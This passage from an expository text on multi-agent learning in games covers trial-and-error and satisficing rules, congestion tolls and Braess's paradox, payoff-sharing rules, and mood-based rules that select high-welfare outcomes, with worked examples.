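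The remaining games have coincidences in their payoffs, such as ties. To handle these, Germano and Lugosi have each agent add small random numbers to its own payoffs before it starts, then play using the altered payoffs. The altered game almost surely has no such coincidences, and each of its equilibria is an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

### Interactive trial and error

Regret testing requires long days because agents need reliable averages. If payoffs contain no noise and the game has a pure equilibrium, agents don't need statistics. *Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) gives each agent a mood, a baseline action and a baseline payoff. Its rule, called interactive trial and error learning, distinguishes a failed experiment from a drop in the payoff of the agent's usual action. The agent can ignore a failed experiment, but a drop in its usual payoff may mean that it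 needs to search.

A content agent plays its baseline action, except that with probability ε it tries another. Watchful and hopeful agents always play their baseline action, and a discontent agent plays a random one. The agent then compares its payoff with its baseline payoff:

| Mood and action | Lower payoff | Same payoff | Higher payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, baseline action | Watchful | Content | Hopeful |
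| Content, experiment | Content, baselines unchanged | Content, baselines unchanged | Content, new action and payoff become the baselines |
| Watchful, baseline action | Discontent | Content | Hopeful |
| Hopeful, baseline action | Watchful | Content | Content, new payoff becomes the baseline |
| Discontent, random action | Content or discontent, by chance | Content or discontent, by chance | Content or discontent, by chance |

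When a discontent agent becomes content, it adopts the action it just played and the payoff it received as its new baselines. The probability of becoming content may depend on the payoffs but must be bounded away from 0 and 1, so a discontent agent may accept a bad result or reject a good one.

Hart and Mas-Colell's 3-by-3 game shows how this frees agents from a loop. If neither agent plays γ, one gets 1 and the other 0, as in matching pennies, and their best replies go round the four cells with α and β. Both agents get 1 at (γ, γ). Suppose both are content at (α, α), where agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 0:

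| Stage | Joint action | Payoffs | Agent 1's mood afterwards | Agent 2's mood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (α, β), as agent 2 experiments | 0, 1 | Watchful | Content, adopts β |
| 2 | (α, β) | 0, 1 | Discontent | Content |
| 3 | (β, β), as agent 1 draws β | 1, 0 | Discontent | Watchful |
| 4 | (β, β), as agent 1 draws β again | 1, 0 | Discontent | Discontent |
| 5 | (γ, γ), as both draw γ | 1, 1 | Content | Content |

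Agent 2's improvement made agent 1 discontent, and agent 1's random moves then made agent 2 discontent. If a discontent agent becomes content with probability one-half at each stage, agent 2's experiment has a 1 in 15 chance of leading to a stage where both are discontent. At each such stage, they have a 1 in 36 chance of drawing (γ, γ) and both becoming content. If they become content at another pair of actions, the next successful experiment gives them another chance to reach (γ, γ).

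The agents reached the equilibrium (γ, γ) with one experiment but need more than one to leave it. If agent 1 tries α, it still gets 1 and returns to γ. Agent 2 becomes watchful because its payoff falls to 0, but it is content again at the next stage, when agent 1 is back at γ. Agent 1 would have to experiment twice in a row to make agent 2 discontent. Under simple experimentation, by contrast, this equilibrium was easier to leave than to reach.

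Young uses resistance trees to prove that the same comparison holds in general. In every interdependent game with a pure equilibrium, and for any δ > 0, the agents play a pure equilibrium at least a share 1 − δ of the time if ε is small enough. A game is interdependent if, from every joint action, any group that leaves out at least one agent can change an outsider's payoff by changing its own actions. Every game without payoff ties is interdependent, as are many games with ties.

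Interdependence lets discontent spread. If the discontent agents can lower a content agent's payoff, doing so for two stages in a row makes it discontent. If they can only raise its payoff, this takes four stages. Suppose a content agent has been getting 3, and the others' random actions give it 5 for two stages. It becomes hopeful and then content, with a baseline payoff of 5. If the others then return to their earlier actions for two stages, it gets 3 again and becomes watchful and then discontent, although it is no worse off than at the start.

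The theorem can fail without interdependence. Suppose a third agent always gets the same payoff and chooses whether the other two play matching pennies or a game with a pure equilibrium. If it starts out content with matching pennies, neither its own experiments nor the others' actions can change its payoff, so it has no reason to switch and the other two never reach the equilibrium. With only two agents, the theorem holds without interdependence. It also holds for groups that do not affect one another, provided each group is interdependent and has a pure equilibrium.

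Agents that become discontent so easily can also disrupt a group that was doing well. With five drivers on the two roads, the switch that brings the group to an equilibrium lengthens the trip of the driver who had the south road alone from 15 minutes to 25. That driver becomes discontent and starts choosing roads at random. Under simple experimentation, only the driver's baseline payoff would fall. A designer who knows that the game is weakly acyclic therefore has reason to prefer simple experimentation.

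Large groups need very small experiment rates. Suppose 100 content agents are at an equilibrium, each experiments 0.1 per cent of the time, and one particular agent is hurt whenever any other agent experiments. That agent will become discontent, after two bad stages in a row, about once every 120 stages. Young suggests that agents could ignore payoff changes below some tolerance, which would also help with slight noise. The guarantee would then cover approximate equilibria, and it would require that groups can change an outsider's payoff by more than the tolerance.

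Young did not extend the theorem to mixed equilibria. Doing so would require agents to average payoffs over many stages, and interdependence may fail, because an agent can sometimes mix its actions so that nothing the others do affects its average payoff. Later mood-based rules are instead designed to reach outcomes with high welfare.

### Satisficing paths

In all these proofs, agents with no reason to change strategy keep theirs, while the others change freely. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) studies this pattern apart from any particular rule. A satisficing path is a sequence of joint mixed strategies in which any agent playing a best reply keeps its strategy at the next step, while the other agents may switch to any strategy. Every sequence of best replies is a satisficing path, but so are many sequences in which agents make themselves worse off.

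Every finite game has a satisficing path from any joint strategy to a Nash equilibrium, with at most as many steps as there are agents. This had previously been proved only for two-agent games and for games in which all agents are interchangeable.

The three-agent mismatching game, in which each agent wants to differ from the next one round the circle, shows how such a path works. Suppose agents 1 and 2 play A and agent 3 plays B, so that only agent 1 is dissatisfied. Its best reply is B, but then it would match agent 3, and agent 3 would become the only dissatisfied agent. Best replies chase one another round the circle in this way forever. The following path avoids the loop:

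| Step | Probability that agents 1, 2 and 3 play A | Agents not playing a best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3, 1, 0 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 0.3, 1, 0.7 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | None |

At the first step, agent 1 moves only part of the way to its best reply. It remains dissatisfied, and its new strategy makes agent 3 dissatisfied too. Agent 3 then does the same to agent 2. Once all three are dissatisfied, all are free to move, and they go straight to the equilibrium.

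The general proof also adds dissatisfied agents one step at a time. If everyone becomes dissatisfied, they can all jump to any equilibrium. Otherwise they reach a point where the dissatisfied agents cannot make another agent dissatisfied while remaining dissatisfied themselves. The proof then holds the satisfied agents' strategies fixed, which leaves a smaller game among the dissatisfied agents. By Nash's theorem this game has an equilibrium, x*, and the dissatisfied agents move there.

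It remains to show that the satisfied agents are still playing best replies at x*. Yongacoglu and colleagues find joint strategies arbitrarily close to x* at which all the dissatisfied agents are still dissatisfied. The satisfied agents must still be satisfied at each of these, because the dissatisfied agents cannot make any of them dissatisfied by changing strategies in a way that leaves themselves all dissatisfied. Payoffs vary continuously with the strategies, so the satisfied agents are satisfied at x* too.

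If there were no such joint strategies near x*, then at every point close to x* some originally dissatisfied agent would be playing a best reply. The proof draws a straight line from x* to a point close to where the agents started, at which every dissatisfied agent gives positive probability to each of its actions. One of these agents would then be playing a best reply at infinitely many points on the line. Since it gives positive probability to all its actions at those points, the actions must all have the same payoff there. The difference between two actions' payoffs is a polynomial along the line, and a polynomial with infinitely many zeros is zero everywhere. The agent's actions would therefore also have equal payoffs at the far end of the line, so it would be playing a best reply there, which contradicts its being dissatisfied at that point.

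This theorem is consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 impossibility result because an analyst who knows the whole game chooses the steps. Yongacoglu and colleagues say that the proof is not a learning algorithm. Its last step is a jump to an exact equilibrium, which can be prohibitively hard to compute. Agents also cannot rely on finding the equilibrium at random, because the chance of drawing a particular mixed equilibrium exactly is zero if they draw their probabilities from a continuous range.

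A learning rule would therefore need a tolerance, as regret testing does. An agent within ε of its best payoff would also keep its strategy, so fewer agents could change theirs, but there would be more equilibria to reach. Yongacoglu and colleagues do not know whether the theorem still holds for small ε. Their proof depends on exact indifference, so it would not carry over.

Limiting the agents to pure actions removes the problem of exact draws but also removes some of the paths. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* studies agents who repeat their action if it is a best reply and otherwise draw any action at random. One example is a game where better replies fail:

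| | Agent 2: L | Agent 2: C | Agent 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: T** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: M** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Starting from (M, C), better replies cycle forever among the four cells at the lower right. Under the random rule, agent 2 may instead draw L at (M, C), which lowers its payoff from 1 to 0 and agent 1's from 2 to 0. Both agents are then dissatisfied and may draw (T, L) together. Reaching (T, L) from (M, C) takes 24 stages on average.

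The same rule never reaches (γ, γ) in Hart and Mas-Colell's game because that game has payoff ties. At (T, L), each agent would lose by switching, so once either agent plays its part of the equilibrium, the other cannot be satisfied with anything else. In a two-agent game with a pure equilibrium, the rule reaches equilibrium as long as one of the agents would lose by switching away from the pure equilibrium.

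### Is this exhaustive search?

These rules find an equilibrium largely by trying joint strategies until one happens to work. Hart and Mas-Colell call such exhaustive experimentation a key ingredient of the rules that succeed and argue that it is hard to avoid. Even the mild requirement that agents never play their currently worst action prevents convergence to equilibrium in the mismatching game, because an agent with two actions must then always play a best reply. Germano and Lugosi also describe their procedure as a kind of exhaustive search and report that its running time grows at least exponentially with the numbers of agents and actions.

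Foster and Young show that a dissatisfied agent can usually switch to the action that did best in its trials and draw a random strategy only occasionally. This makes the agent's behaviour more sensible, but their guarantee still relies on the random draws, so it does not imply a faster search.

Yongacoglu and colleagues contrast satisficing with a search in which everyone redraws until the joint strategy is an equilibrium. An agent in that search would have to know whether all the others were satisfied, while a satisficing agent needs to check only its own payoffs. This answers the objection about information but not about time, because the agents who checked only their own payoffs took longer in the matching-pennies example.

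The objection that these rules are random search applies fully to Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, whose agents draw actions at random until they hit the same equilibrium twice. It applies less to interactive trial and error, because content agents move only to actions that pay more and may reach an equilibrium without any random search. But when better replies don't lead to an equilibrium, Young's proof relies on every agent being discontent and all of them drawing their equilibrium actions at the same time. For ten agents with ten actions each and a single equilibrium, the chance of this at any one stage is at most 1 in 10 billion.

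Yongacoglu and colleagues propose a compromise in which agents improve their payoffs in the usual way and make random or harmful changes only when they detect that play is cycling. They offer this as a design principle and do not give a specific rule with a proof of convergence.

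## Choosing the agents' payoffs

A learning rule that leads agents to equilibrium can do no better than the game's best equilibrium, but a designer who also chooses the payoffs can change the equilibria.

### A free road that lengthens every trip

Marden and colleagues tested their rules on a network in which 1,000 vehicles make a trip in two halves. In each half, a vehicle takes either a short road, which costs k/1000 when k vehicles use it, or a long road, which always costs 1. The upper route has the short road first, and the lower route has it second. A free link in the middle lets vehicles switch routes, so they can combine either road in the first half with either road in the second.

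Even with all 1,000 vehicles on it, a short road takes no longer than a long one. So at equilibrium everyone takes the short road in both halves, except that a tie allows one vehicle in each half to take the long road. When everyone takes the short roads, each trip takes 2 units of time, for a total of 2,000. If 500 vehicles took the upper route and 500 the lower, each trip would take 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, for a total of 1,500. That even split would be the equilibrium without the link, so opening a link that takes no time to cross makes every trip a third longer. Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968.

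Once the link is open, the even split is no longer an equilibrium. A vehicle on the upper route can use the link to reach the second short road, where it becomes the 501st vehicle and its cost is 0.501 instead of 1. This saves it 0.499 but adds 0.001 to the cost of each of the 500 vehicles already there, a total of 0.5 that its own payoff does not include.

### Tolls that make the total the potential

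A toll can charge each vehicle for the delay it causes the others. If k vehicles use a road with cost c(k), the toll is

t(k) = (k − 1)[c(k) − c(k − 1)]

Adding the toll to the road's own cost gives

c(k) + t(k) = k·c(k) − (k − 1)·c(k − 1)

which is exactly how much the last vehicle to join raises the road's total cost. The game with tolls is still a congestion game, so its potential is minus the sum of these charges for 1, 2, …, k vehicles, added up over all the roads. In that sum, each term (k − 1)·c(k − 1) cancels against the one before it, and only k·c(k) remains. The potential is therefore minus the total cost of all trips, and any joint action with the lowest possible total is an equilibrium. The same cancellation works for any objective that is a sum over roads. If k vehicles on a road cost the designer F(k), each vehicle there should pay F(k) − F(k − 1) in all.

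In the Braess network, a short road used by k vehicles costs (2k − 1)/1000 with its toll. This cost is 0.999 with 500 vehicles and 1.001 with 501, so every equilibrium has exactly 500 vehicles on each short road.

Marden and colleagues simulated the network for 10,000 rounds using simple experimentation, with each vehicle experimenting 0.25 per cent of the time. Without tolls, nearly all the vehicles ended up on the two short roads. With tolls, about 500 used each short road and each long road, and the total cost fell to about 1,500. Around half of the vehicles still crossed the link, but this does not raise the total cost as long as the short roads carry 500 each.

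The vehicles also pay 499 in tolls, so their total cost is 1,999, almost the same as before. If the vehicles are robots, this doesn't matter, because the toll is only a number in a program. Human drivers gain only if someone refunds the tolls.

### The noisy simulation and its theorem

Marden and colleagues also simulated the network without tolls but with random errors, of standard deviation about 0.32, in the measured costs. The vehicles used sample experimentation with phases of 500,000 stages, an experiment rate of 0.25 per cent, a tolerance δ of 0.002 and an inertia of 0.85. Most of the traffic came to use the route with both short roads, as expected.

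These settings are far outside the conditions of the theorem, however. It requires 1 − (1 − ε)^n to be less than δ/4, which is 0.0005, but with 1,000 vehicles and ε = 0.0025 the value is about 0.92. The tolerance, δ = 0.002, is also too large, because payoffs in this network can differ by as little as 0.001. Even at this tolerance, a vehicle could experiment only about once in two million stages, or once in four phases. The payoff estimates are also too noisy, because each vehicle tries each alternative route only about 420 times per phase, which leaves a typical error of 0.016 in the average, eight times the tolerance.

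The run worked reasonably well anyway because the theorem has to cover games in which one agent's experiment can change another's payoff by the full range, whereas a single vehicle on these roads changes a cost by 0.001. The simulation is therefore evidence about traffic with many small vehicles and doesn't illustrate the theorem.

### How bad the worst equilibrium can be

Besides leaving worse equilibria in place, the toll can create new ones. Suppose three drivers are arranged in a circle, each with a main road and a side road. Using a main road costs each driver 2 times the number of vehicles on it, and using a side road costs each driver the number of vehicles on it. A driver can go direct, using its own two roads, or take a detour over the other two drivers' main roads and the previous driver's side road. If all three go direct, each has a cost of 2 + 1 = 3, for a total of 9. If all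 three take the detour, each has a cost of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, for a total of 27.

Without tolls, going direct costs less whatever the others do. With tolls, the detour costs 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 when everyone takes it. A driver who switched to the direct trip would be the third vehicle on its main road and the second on its side road, at a cost of 10 + 3 = 13. Nobody gains by switching, so the worst outcome is now an equilibrium. If the main roads cost 1.9 per vehicle instead of 2, each driver would lose by switching, and the total would still be almost three times the minimum.

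Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that three is the limit for this toll when each road's cost grows in a straight line with its traffic. The table gives the largest possible ratio, over all networks, between the total cost at the worst equilibrium and the lowest total cost:

| Toll on each road | Straight-line costs | Quadratic costs |
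|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 9.58 |
| The toll t(k) above | 3.00 | 13.00 |
| Best fixed toll, using only that road's cost function | 2.15 | 5.33 |
| Best toll that varies with traffic, using only that road's cost function | 2.012 | 5.10 |
| Earlier tolls that use information about the whole network | 2 | 5 |

A designer who worries about the worst case should therefore not use t(k). The best alternatives come from solving one linear program for each basic type of cost function, and they need hardly any more information. They also stay valid when drivers change their destinations or the city adds a road, whereas tolls based on the whole network may need recalculating. The bounds also hold for coarse correlated equilibria, so they cover the long-run frequencies of play under regret matching.

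These are worst cases over all networks, and many networks do much better, as the Braess network does with t(k). Paccagnan and colleagues note that t(k) becomes optimal if the network stays fixed while the number of vehicles grows. The outcome also depends on the learning rule. Log-linear learning at low noise favours the state with the highest potential, which under t(k) is the one with the lowest total cost, so it would lead the three drivers to the direct trips. Simple experimentation does not favour that state over other equilibria.

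### Marginal contributions and Shapley values

The same idea applies to sensors that share areas or machines that share jobs. Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Distributed Welfare Games*, treat the assignment of payoffs as central to using games to allocate resources. Let W(S) be the value a resource produces when the set of agents S uses it. For a road, W(S) is minus the total cost of the trips on it. An agent's marginal contribution is W(S) minus the value the resource would produce without that agent. An agent's Shapley value is the average value it adds when the agents in S arrive one at a time in a uniformly random order.

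If W depends only on the number of agents, the Shapley value is an equal share. A driver without tolls bears an equal share of the road's total cost, which is the Shapley rule, and a driver who pays t(k) bears its marginal contribution. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, compare the two rules:

| | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
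|---|---|---|
| Potential game | Yes, and the potential is the total value | Yes, but the potential is usually something else |
| Best outcome is always an equilibrium | Yes | No |
| Payoffs add up to the value produced | Not in general | Yes |
| Values of W needed by one of 30 agents on a resource | 2 | About a billion, unless W has a simple form |

Suppose two sensors can each watch area A, worth 12, or area B, worth 5, and a second sensor in the same area adds no value. The best outcome is one sensor on each area, for a total of 17. If payoffs are Shapley values, a sensor that shares A gets 6, which is more than the 5 it would get from watching B alone, so both watch A and the total is 12. If payoffs are marginal contributions, a sensor that shares A gets 0, so the sensors watch different areas.

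Shapley values can also lead to a better outcome than marginal contributions. Suppose sensor 1 can watch A, worth 10, or B, worth 9, while sensor 2 can watch A or C, worth 1. If sensor 1 starts on A and sensor 2 on C, the total is 11. Under marginal contributions neither sensor moves, because sensor 2 would get 0 for joining sensor 1 on A, and sensor 1 would get less on B. Under Shapley values sensor 2 would get 5 for joining, so it moves to A. Sensor 1 then gets only 5 on A, so it moves to B for 9, and the total rises to 19.

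Under either rule, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible value in problems like these, where more agents never reduce the value and each extra agent adds no more than it would have added to a smaller group. At an equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching to its part of the best joint action. Both rules give an agent a payoff at least as large as the value it adds, so the equilibrium payoffs sum to at least the value that all those switches would add. They also sum to no more than the equilibrium value, so the best value is at most twice the equilibrium value.

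*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) designs the sharing formula itself, and scores each formula by the fraction of the best possible value that its worst equilibrium is guaranteed to reach. For the two standard formulas, *Distributed control and game design* (2019) reduces this score to a comparison of n numbers for marginal contributions and n(n + 1)/2 for Shapley values, where n is the number of agents. With 100 agents, that is 100 and 5,050 numbers, so a designer can check the guarantee before building anything.

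When payoffs are real money, as when firms divide a cost, they must add up to the value produced. This requirement can reduce the total value even at the best equilibrium. Suppose each of ten sensors can watch either one area worth 10 or one of nine others worth 0.99 each. Under Shapley values, every sensor gets at least 1 from the first area and at most 0.99 from any other, so all ten watch the first and produce 10 out of a possible 18.91. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report that for some value functions, no choice of weights for the agents avoids losing about half the possible value.

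One theorem covers the case where a designer fixes the value functions and wants a pure equilibrium to exist whatever resources and actions the agents have. Any sharing rule that achieves this must be a weighted form of the Shapley value, possibly applied to a different value function, and every such rule produces a slight variant of a weighted potential game. The designer therefore gains no freedom by looking beyond potential games. Other rules may work if the designer needs an equilibrium only for one particular set of actions.

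### When nobody can compute the contribution

Computing an agent's marginal contribution requires knowing what would happen without that agent. The traffic toll depends only on the number of vehicles on a road and that road's cost function, so roadside equipment can compute it and the vehicle only has to receive its payoff. No such formula is available for a wind farm. Marden, Young and Pao (2011) explain in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* that each turbine slows the wind for those behind it, and that engineers understand these wakes poorly. The turbines also cannot observe one another's settings.

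Suppose a front turbine can produce 10 units and leave enough wind for the one behind to produce 4, or produce 9 and leave enough for 7. If it maximises its own output, it produces 10, and the farm produces 14 units instead of 16. A payoff equal to its marginal contribution would favour the lower setting, but calculating that payoff requires knowing how the wake affects the other turbine. If every turbine received the farm's total output as its payoff, safe experimentation would apply without a model of the wakes, but the farm would need a channel that reports the total to every turbine. Without that channel, each turbine can learn only from its own output, and the designer must look for a learning rule that finds good outcomes without changing the payoffs.

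### Agents with different owners

A city can charge tolls, but drivers still have their own aims, and one of them may do better by ignoring the prescribed learning rule. If the first section's two drivers both start on the north road and driver 1 refuses to move, driver 2 eventually goes south, and driver 1 gets the faster trip from then on.

Play still reaches an equilibrium in that case. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, gives a game in which an agent gains by keeping play away from equilibrium:

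| | Agent 2: L | Agent 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: U** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Agent 1: D** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Agent 1 always gets more from U than from D, so the only equilibrium is (U, R), where each agent gets 13. If agent 1 got 17 from D against L and 14 against R, instead of 15 and 9, the only equilibrium would be (D, L). If agent 2's rule is uncoupled, it responds the same way in both games. Agent 1 can therefore act as if it had the higher payoffs until play settles at (D, L), where it gets 15 and agent 2 gets 7.

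Schipper proves that this problem is general. If an uncoupled rule settles at an equilibrium in every game with a pure equilibrium, agents who care about their long-run payoffs averaged over all games will not want to follow it when the others do. The result holds even if the rule only has to work in ordinal potential games, or in games with two agents and two actions each. People do exploit such rules. In one experiment that Schipper describes, a person played a market game against a computer that made best replies, and earned more than they would have by committing to the best fixed quantity.

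Agents have no reason to mislead one another in games where one outcome is better for every agent than all the others. For example, vans of one company that share a payoff have no reason to mislead one another, but vans of rival companies may.

Owners may also change the payoffs by paying one another. In the earlier example, two drivers both take the narrow road and spend 19 minutes each, although if one moved to the wide road, that driver would spend 20 minutes and the other 10. Suppose driver 1 promises driver 2 money worth two minutes whenever driver 2 takes the wide road. Driver 2 then prefers the wide road, because 20 minutes less the payment is equivalent to 18. Driver 1 drives for 10 minutes and pays the equivalent of two more, for a total of 12. Both are better off, without a toll or a designer.

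*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies such promises among agents whose average regret falls to zero, as it does under regret matching. If the outcome with the highest welfare is an equilibrium that the agents do not reach on their own, at least one owner gains by promising payments that make it the only long-run result. Almost nobody has to pay, because the promises mostly concern actions that the agents stop taking. If the best outcome is not an equilibrium, an owner can still gain from inducing it when the rise in welfare exceeds the compensation the others need.

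With two agents, an equilibrium in these promises never leaves either worse off than without payments, but outsiders can lose. Kolumbus and colleagues show that in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the bidder with the highest value can pay the others a tiny amount to bid zero. The bidders then keep the whole value of the item, and the seller's revenue falls to almost nothing.

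## Rules that select efficient outcomes

A designer who cannot charge tolls or measure each agent's contribution can still choose a learning rule that favours high welfare. The rules in this section do this by making agents more likely to settle on an action the higher its payoff, and each agent needs to observe only its own payoff.

### Choosing among equilibria

Pradelski and Young start from Young's rule with four moods (content, watchful, hopeful and discontent) and change how agents accept new actions. A content agent whose experiment raises its payoff by Δ adopts the new action with probability ε^G(Δ). A discontent agent draws actions at random, and if one pays u, it accepts that action with probability ε^F(u). Here ε is the experiment rate and

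G(Δ) = g_0 − g_1·Δ and F(u) = f_0 − f_1·u

with positive g_1 and f_1. A content agent therefore responds to the gain, while a discontent agent responds to the level of its payoff, on the reasoning that its old baseline matters less after it has tried many actions. The logarithm of each probability is linear in the payoff, so this is a variant of log-linear learning. For n agents, G must stay between 0 and 1/2, and F between 0 and 1/(2n).

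Pradelski and Young (2012) prove that under their learning rule, in every interdependent game with a pure equilibrium, the stochastically stable states are the pure equilibria with the highest welfare among all pure equilibria. Leaving an equilibrium takes two experiments and so has resistance 2. Leaving any other joint action takes one accepted experiment, with resistance below 1.5. If all agents are discontent, settling on a joint action has a resistance equal to the sum of the F(u_i), which is below 1/2. The minimum-resistance tree rooted at a joint action includes the resistance of settling on it but not the resistance of leaving it. A tree rooted at an equilibrium therefore has lower total resistance than one rooted at any other joint action, and among equilibria, the one with the highest welfare has the lowest resistance to settle on.

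Their example is a coordination game:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 40, 40 | 30, 10 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 10, 30 | 50, 50 |

An agent loses 30 if it alone leaves (A, A) but only 20 if it alone leaves (B, B), so log-linear learning favours (A, A). Pradelski and Young's rule instead favours (B, B), where both agents get more.

However, the preference can be very weak. With their settings, F(u) = 0.1 − 0.001u and G(Δ) = 0.5 − 0.01Δ, the minimum-resistance tree has resistance 4.50 for (B, B) and 4.52 for (A, A). The odds in favour of (B, B) therefore grow only as ε^(−0.02), and increasing them tenfold requires dividing ε by 10^50. Even with the steepest F that the theorem allows in this game, a tenfold increase requires dividing ε by about 10^8.

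### When no pure equilibrium exists

Pradelski and Young's theorem also covers interdependent games without a pure equilibrium. Let W be the welfare of a joint action and S the largest gain that any agent could get by switching alone. The stochastically stable joint actions are then those that maximise f_1·W − g_1·S. In their example, better replies go round in a loop:

| Joint action | Payoffs | Welfare W | Largest gain S |
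|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 30, 30 | 60 | 10 |
| (A, B) | 0, 40 | 40 | 10 |
| (B, A) | 24, 23 | 47 | 6 |
| (B, B) | 10, 20 | 30 | 3 |

If g_1/f_1 is below 3.25, the rule selects (A, A), which has the highest welfare. Between 3.25 and 5.67 it selects (B, A), and above 5.67 it selects (B, B), where neither agent gains much by switching actions. The designer can therefore balance welfare against stability by setting the slopes f_1 and g_1.

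### Maximising welfare without equilibrium

Choosing the best equilibrium does not help if every equilibrium is poor. In the earlier example of the wide and narrow roads, the only equilibrium puts both drivers on the narrow road, for a total of 38 minutes instead of 30. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden and colleagues give a simpler rule that maximises welfare whether or not the result is an equilibrium.

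All payoffs must be at least 0 and less than 1. Each agent has a baseline action, a baseline payoff and one of two moods, content or discontent. A content agent plays its baseline action with probability 1 − ε^c and otherwise picks another at random, where c is a constant greater than the number of agents n. A discontent agent picks any action at random. The agent then updates its state:

- If it was content and both its action and its payoff match its baselines, nothing changes.
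- Otherwise, the action it just played and the payoff u it received become its baselines. It becomes content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent with the remaining probability.

Even a rise in payoff can make a content agent discontent. Every joint action is therefore equally hard to leave, so the agents' long-run behaviour depends on how readily they settle on each one.

The theorem states that in an interdependent game, the stochastically stable states are those in which all agents are content, their baseline payoffs are correct, and their baseline actions maximise welfare. The proof uses resistance trees. With ε = 0, the recurrent classes are the states where all agents are content with correct baselines, one for each joint action, and a single class where all agents are discontent. Write C0 for the set of content states. By interdependence, any mixture of content and discontent agents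 eventually becomes all discontent. The resistances are:

- c from a content state to the discontent class, because one experiment can start the spread of discontent;
- Σ(1 − u_i) from the discontent class to a content state with payoffs u_i, because every agent has to accept its payoff;
- at least c from one content state to another.

Now build a tree rooted at a content state z. Every other content state has an arrow to the discontent class, and the discontent class has an arrow to z. The total resistance is

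c(|C0| − 1) + Σ(1 − u_i)

No tree rooted at z has lower total resistance. In any such tree, the path from the discontent class to z passes through some number m of other content states. Leaving those states adds at least mc to the total, and every agent must accept its payoff at z along the way, which adds at least Σ(1 − u_i). We can therefore replace the path with a direct arrow from the discontent class to z and an arrow from each of the m states to the discontent class without raising the total. We can also redirect any other arrow between content states to the discontent class without raising it. The result is the tree above.

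The formula is therefore the stochastic potential of z, and it is lowest where the sum of payoffs, W, is highest. A tree rooted at the discontent class has a higher total resistance, c|C0|, because c exceeds n. For small ε, the long-run probability of a joint action is of order ε^(−W), up to a common factor. This is the log-linear distribution with welfare W in place of the game's potential function.

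### A prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0.9 and the other gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to defect.

| Joint action | Welfare | Stochastic potential |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.2 | 3c + 0.8 |
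| Only one defects | 0.9 | 3c + 1.1 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 3c + 1.6 |

The rule selects mutual cooperation and favours the equilibrium, mutual defection, least of all the joint actions. Suppose ε is 0.01, both agents are cooperating, and agent 1 tries defecting. Agent 1 receives 0.9, which it accepts with probability 63 per cent. Agent 2 receives 0, which makes it discontent with probability 99 per cent. While discontent, agent 2 picks actions at random. When it defects, agent 1's payoff falls to 0.2, which agent 1 accepts with probability only 2.5 per cent. Usually both agents soon become discontent and search until they settle again.

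Working through the Markov chain with c = 2.1 gives these approximate shares of the time when both agents are content:

| ε | Both cooperate | Only one defects | Both defect | Average time until someone experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 62% | 33% | 5% | 7,900 stages |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 126 million stages |

### What the agents give up

Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain 0.3 by defecting. The agents keep cooperating only because their programs do not search for the best reply. In repeated games, agents can also sustain cooperation by punishing those who defect, but only if they can observe one another's behaviour. The two-mood rule therefore suits turbines with one owner better than vans owned by rival companies.

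The selected outcome also depends on the units of each agent's payoffs. If a programmer divides agent 1's payoffs by ten, mutual cooperation has a welfare of 0.66, while the outcome where agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects has 0.9. The rule therefore selects the second outcome, and agent 1 gets nothing. Pradelski and Young's rule also gives more weight to agents with larger payoffs.

Noise is also a problem, because a content agent reacts to any change in its payoff. If an agent's payoff for cooperating changes from 0.6 to 0.61, then at ε = 0.01 it stays content only about one time in six. When every payoff contains a small random error, the agents hardly ever settle.

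The rule is slow because c must exceed the number of agents. With ten agents and ε = 0.01, each agent experiments less than once in 10^20 stages on average. Pradelski and Young say their rule might favour good states even at higher experiment rates, and so reach them quickly, but they leave this open.

Menon and Baras (2013), in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality*, strengthened the guarantee for the two-mood rule by lowering ε over time. The probability of playing a joint action with the highest welfare tends to one if the sum of ε_t^c over all stages is infinite, where ε_t is the value of ε at stage t. The schedule ε_t = t^(−1/c) meets this condition, but with c = 2.1, ε takes 250 million stages to fall to 0.0001.

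### Wind farms

The two-mood rule may not suit a wind farm, even though each turbine can measure its own output and the outputs add up to the farm's total. A front turbine affects those behind it, but they do not affect it, so the farm may not be interdependent. In the previous section's example with two turbines, the front one's output does not change when the rear one is discontent. The front turbine settles according to its own output, so the rule favours its higher setting, and the farm produces 14 units instead of 16.

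Marden and colleagues show the same failure in a small game where agent 1 gets 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B whatever agent 2 does, while agent 2's payoff depends on agent 1's action. The best joint action is (B, B), with a welfare of 1, but (A, A), with a welfare of 3/4, is stochastically stable.

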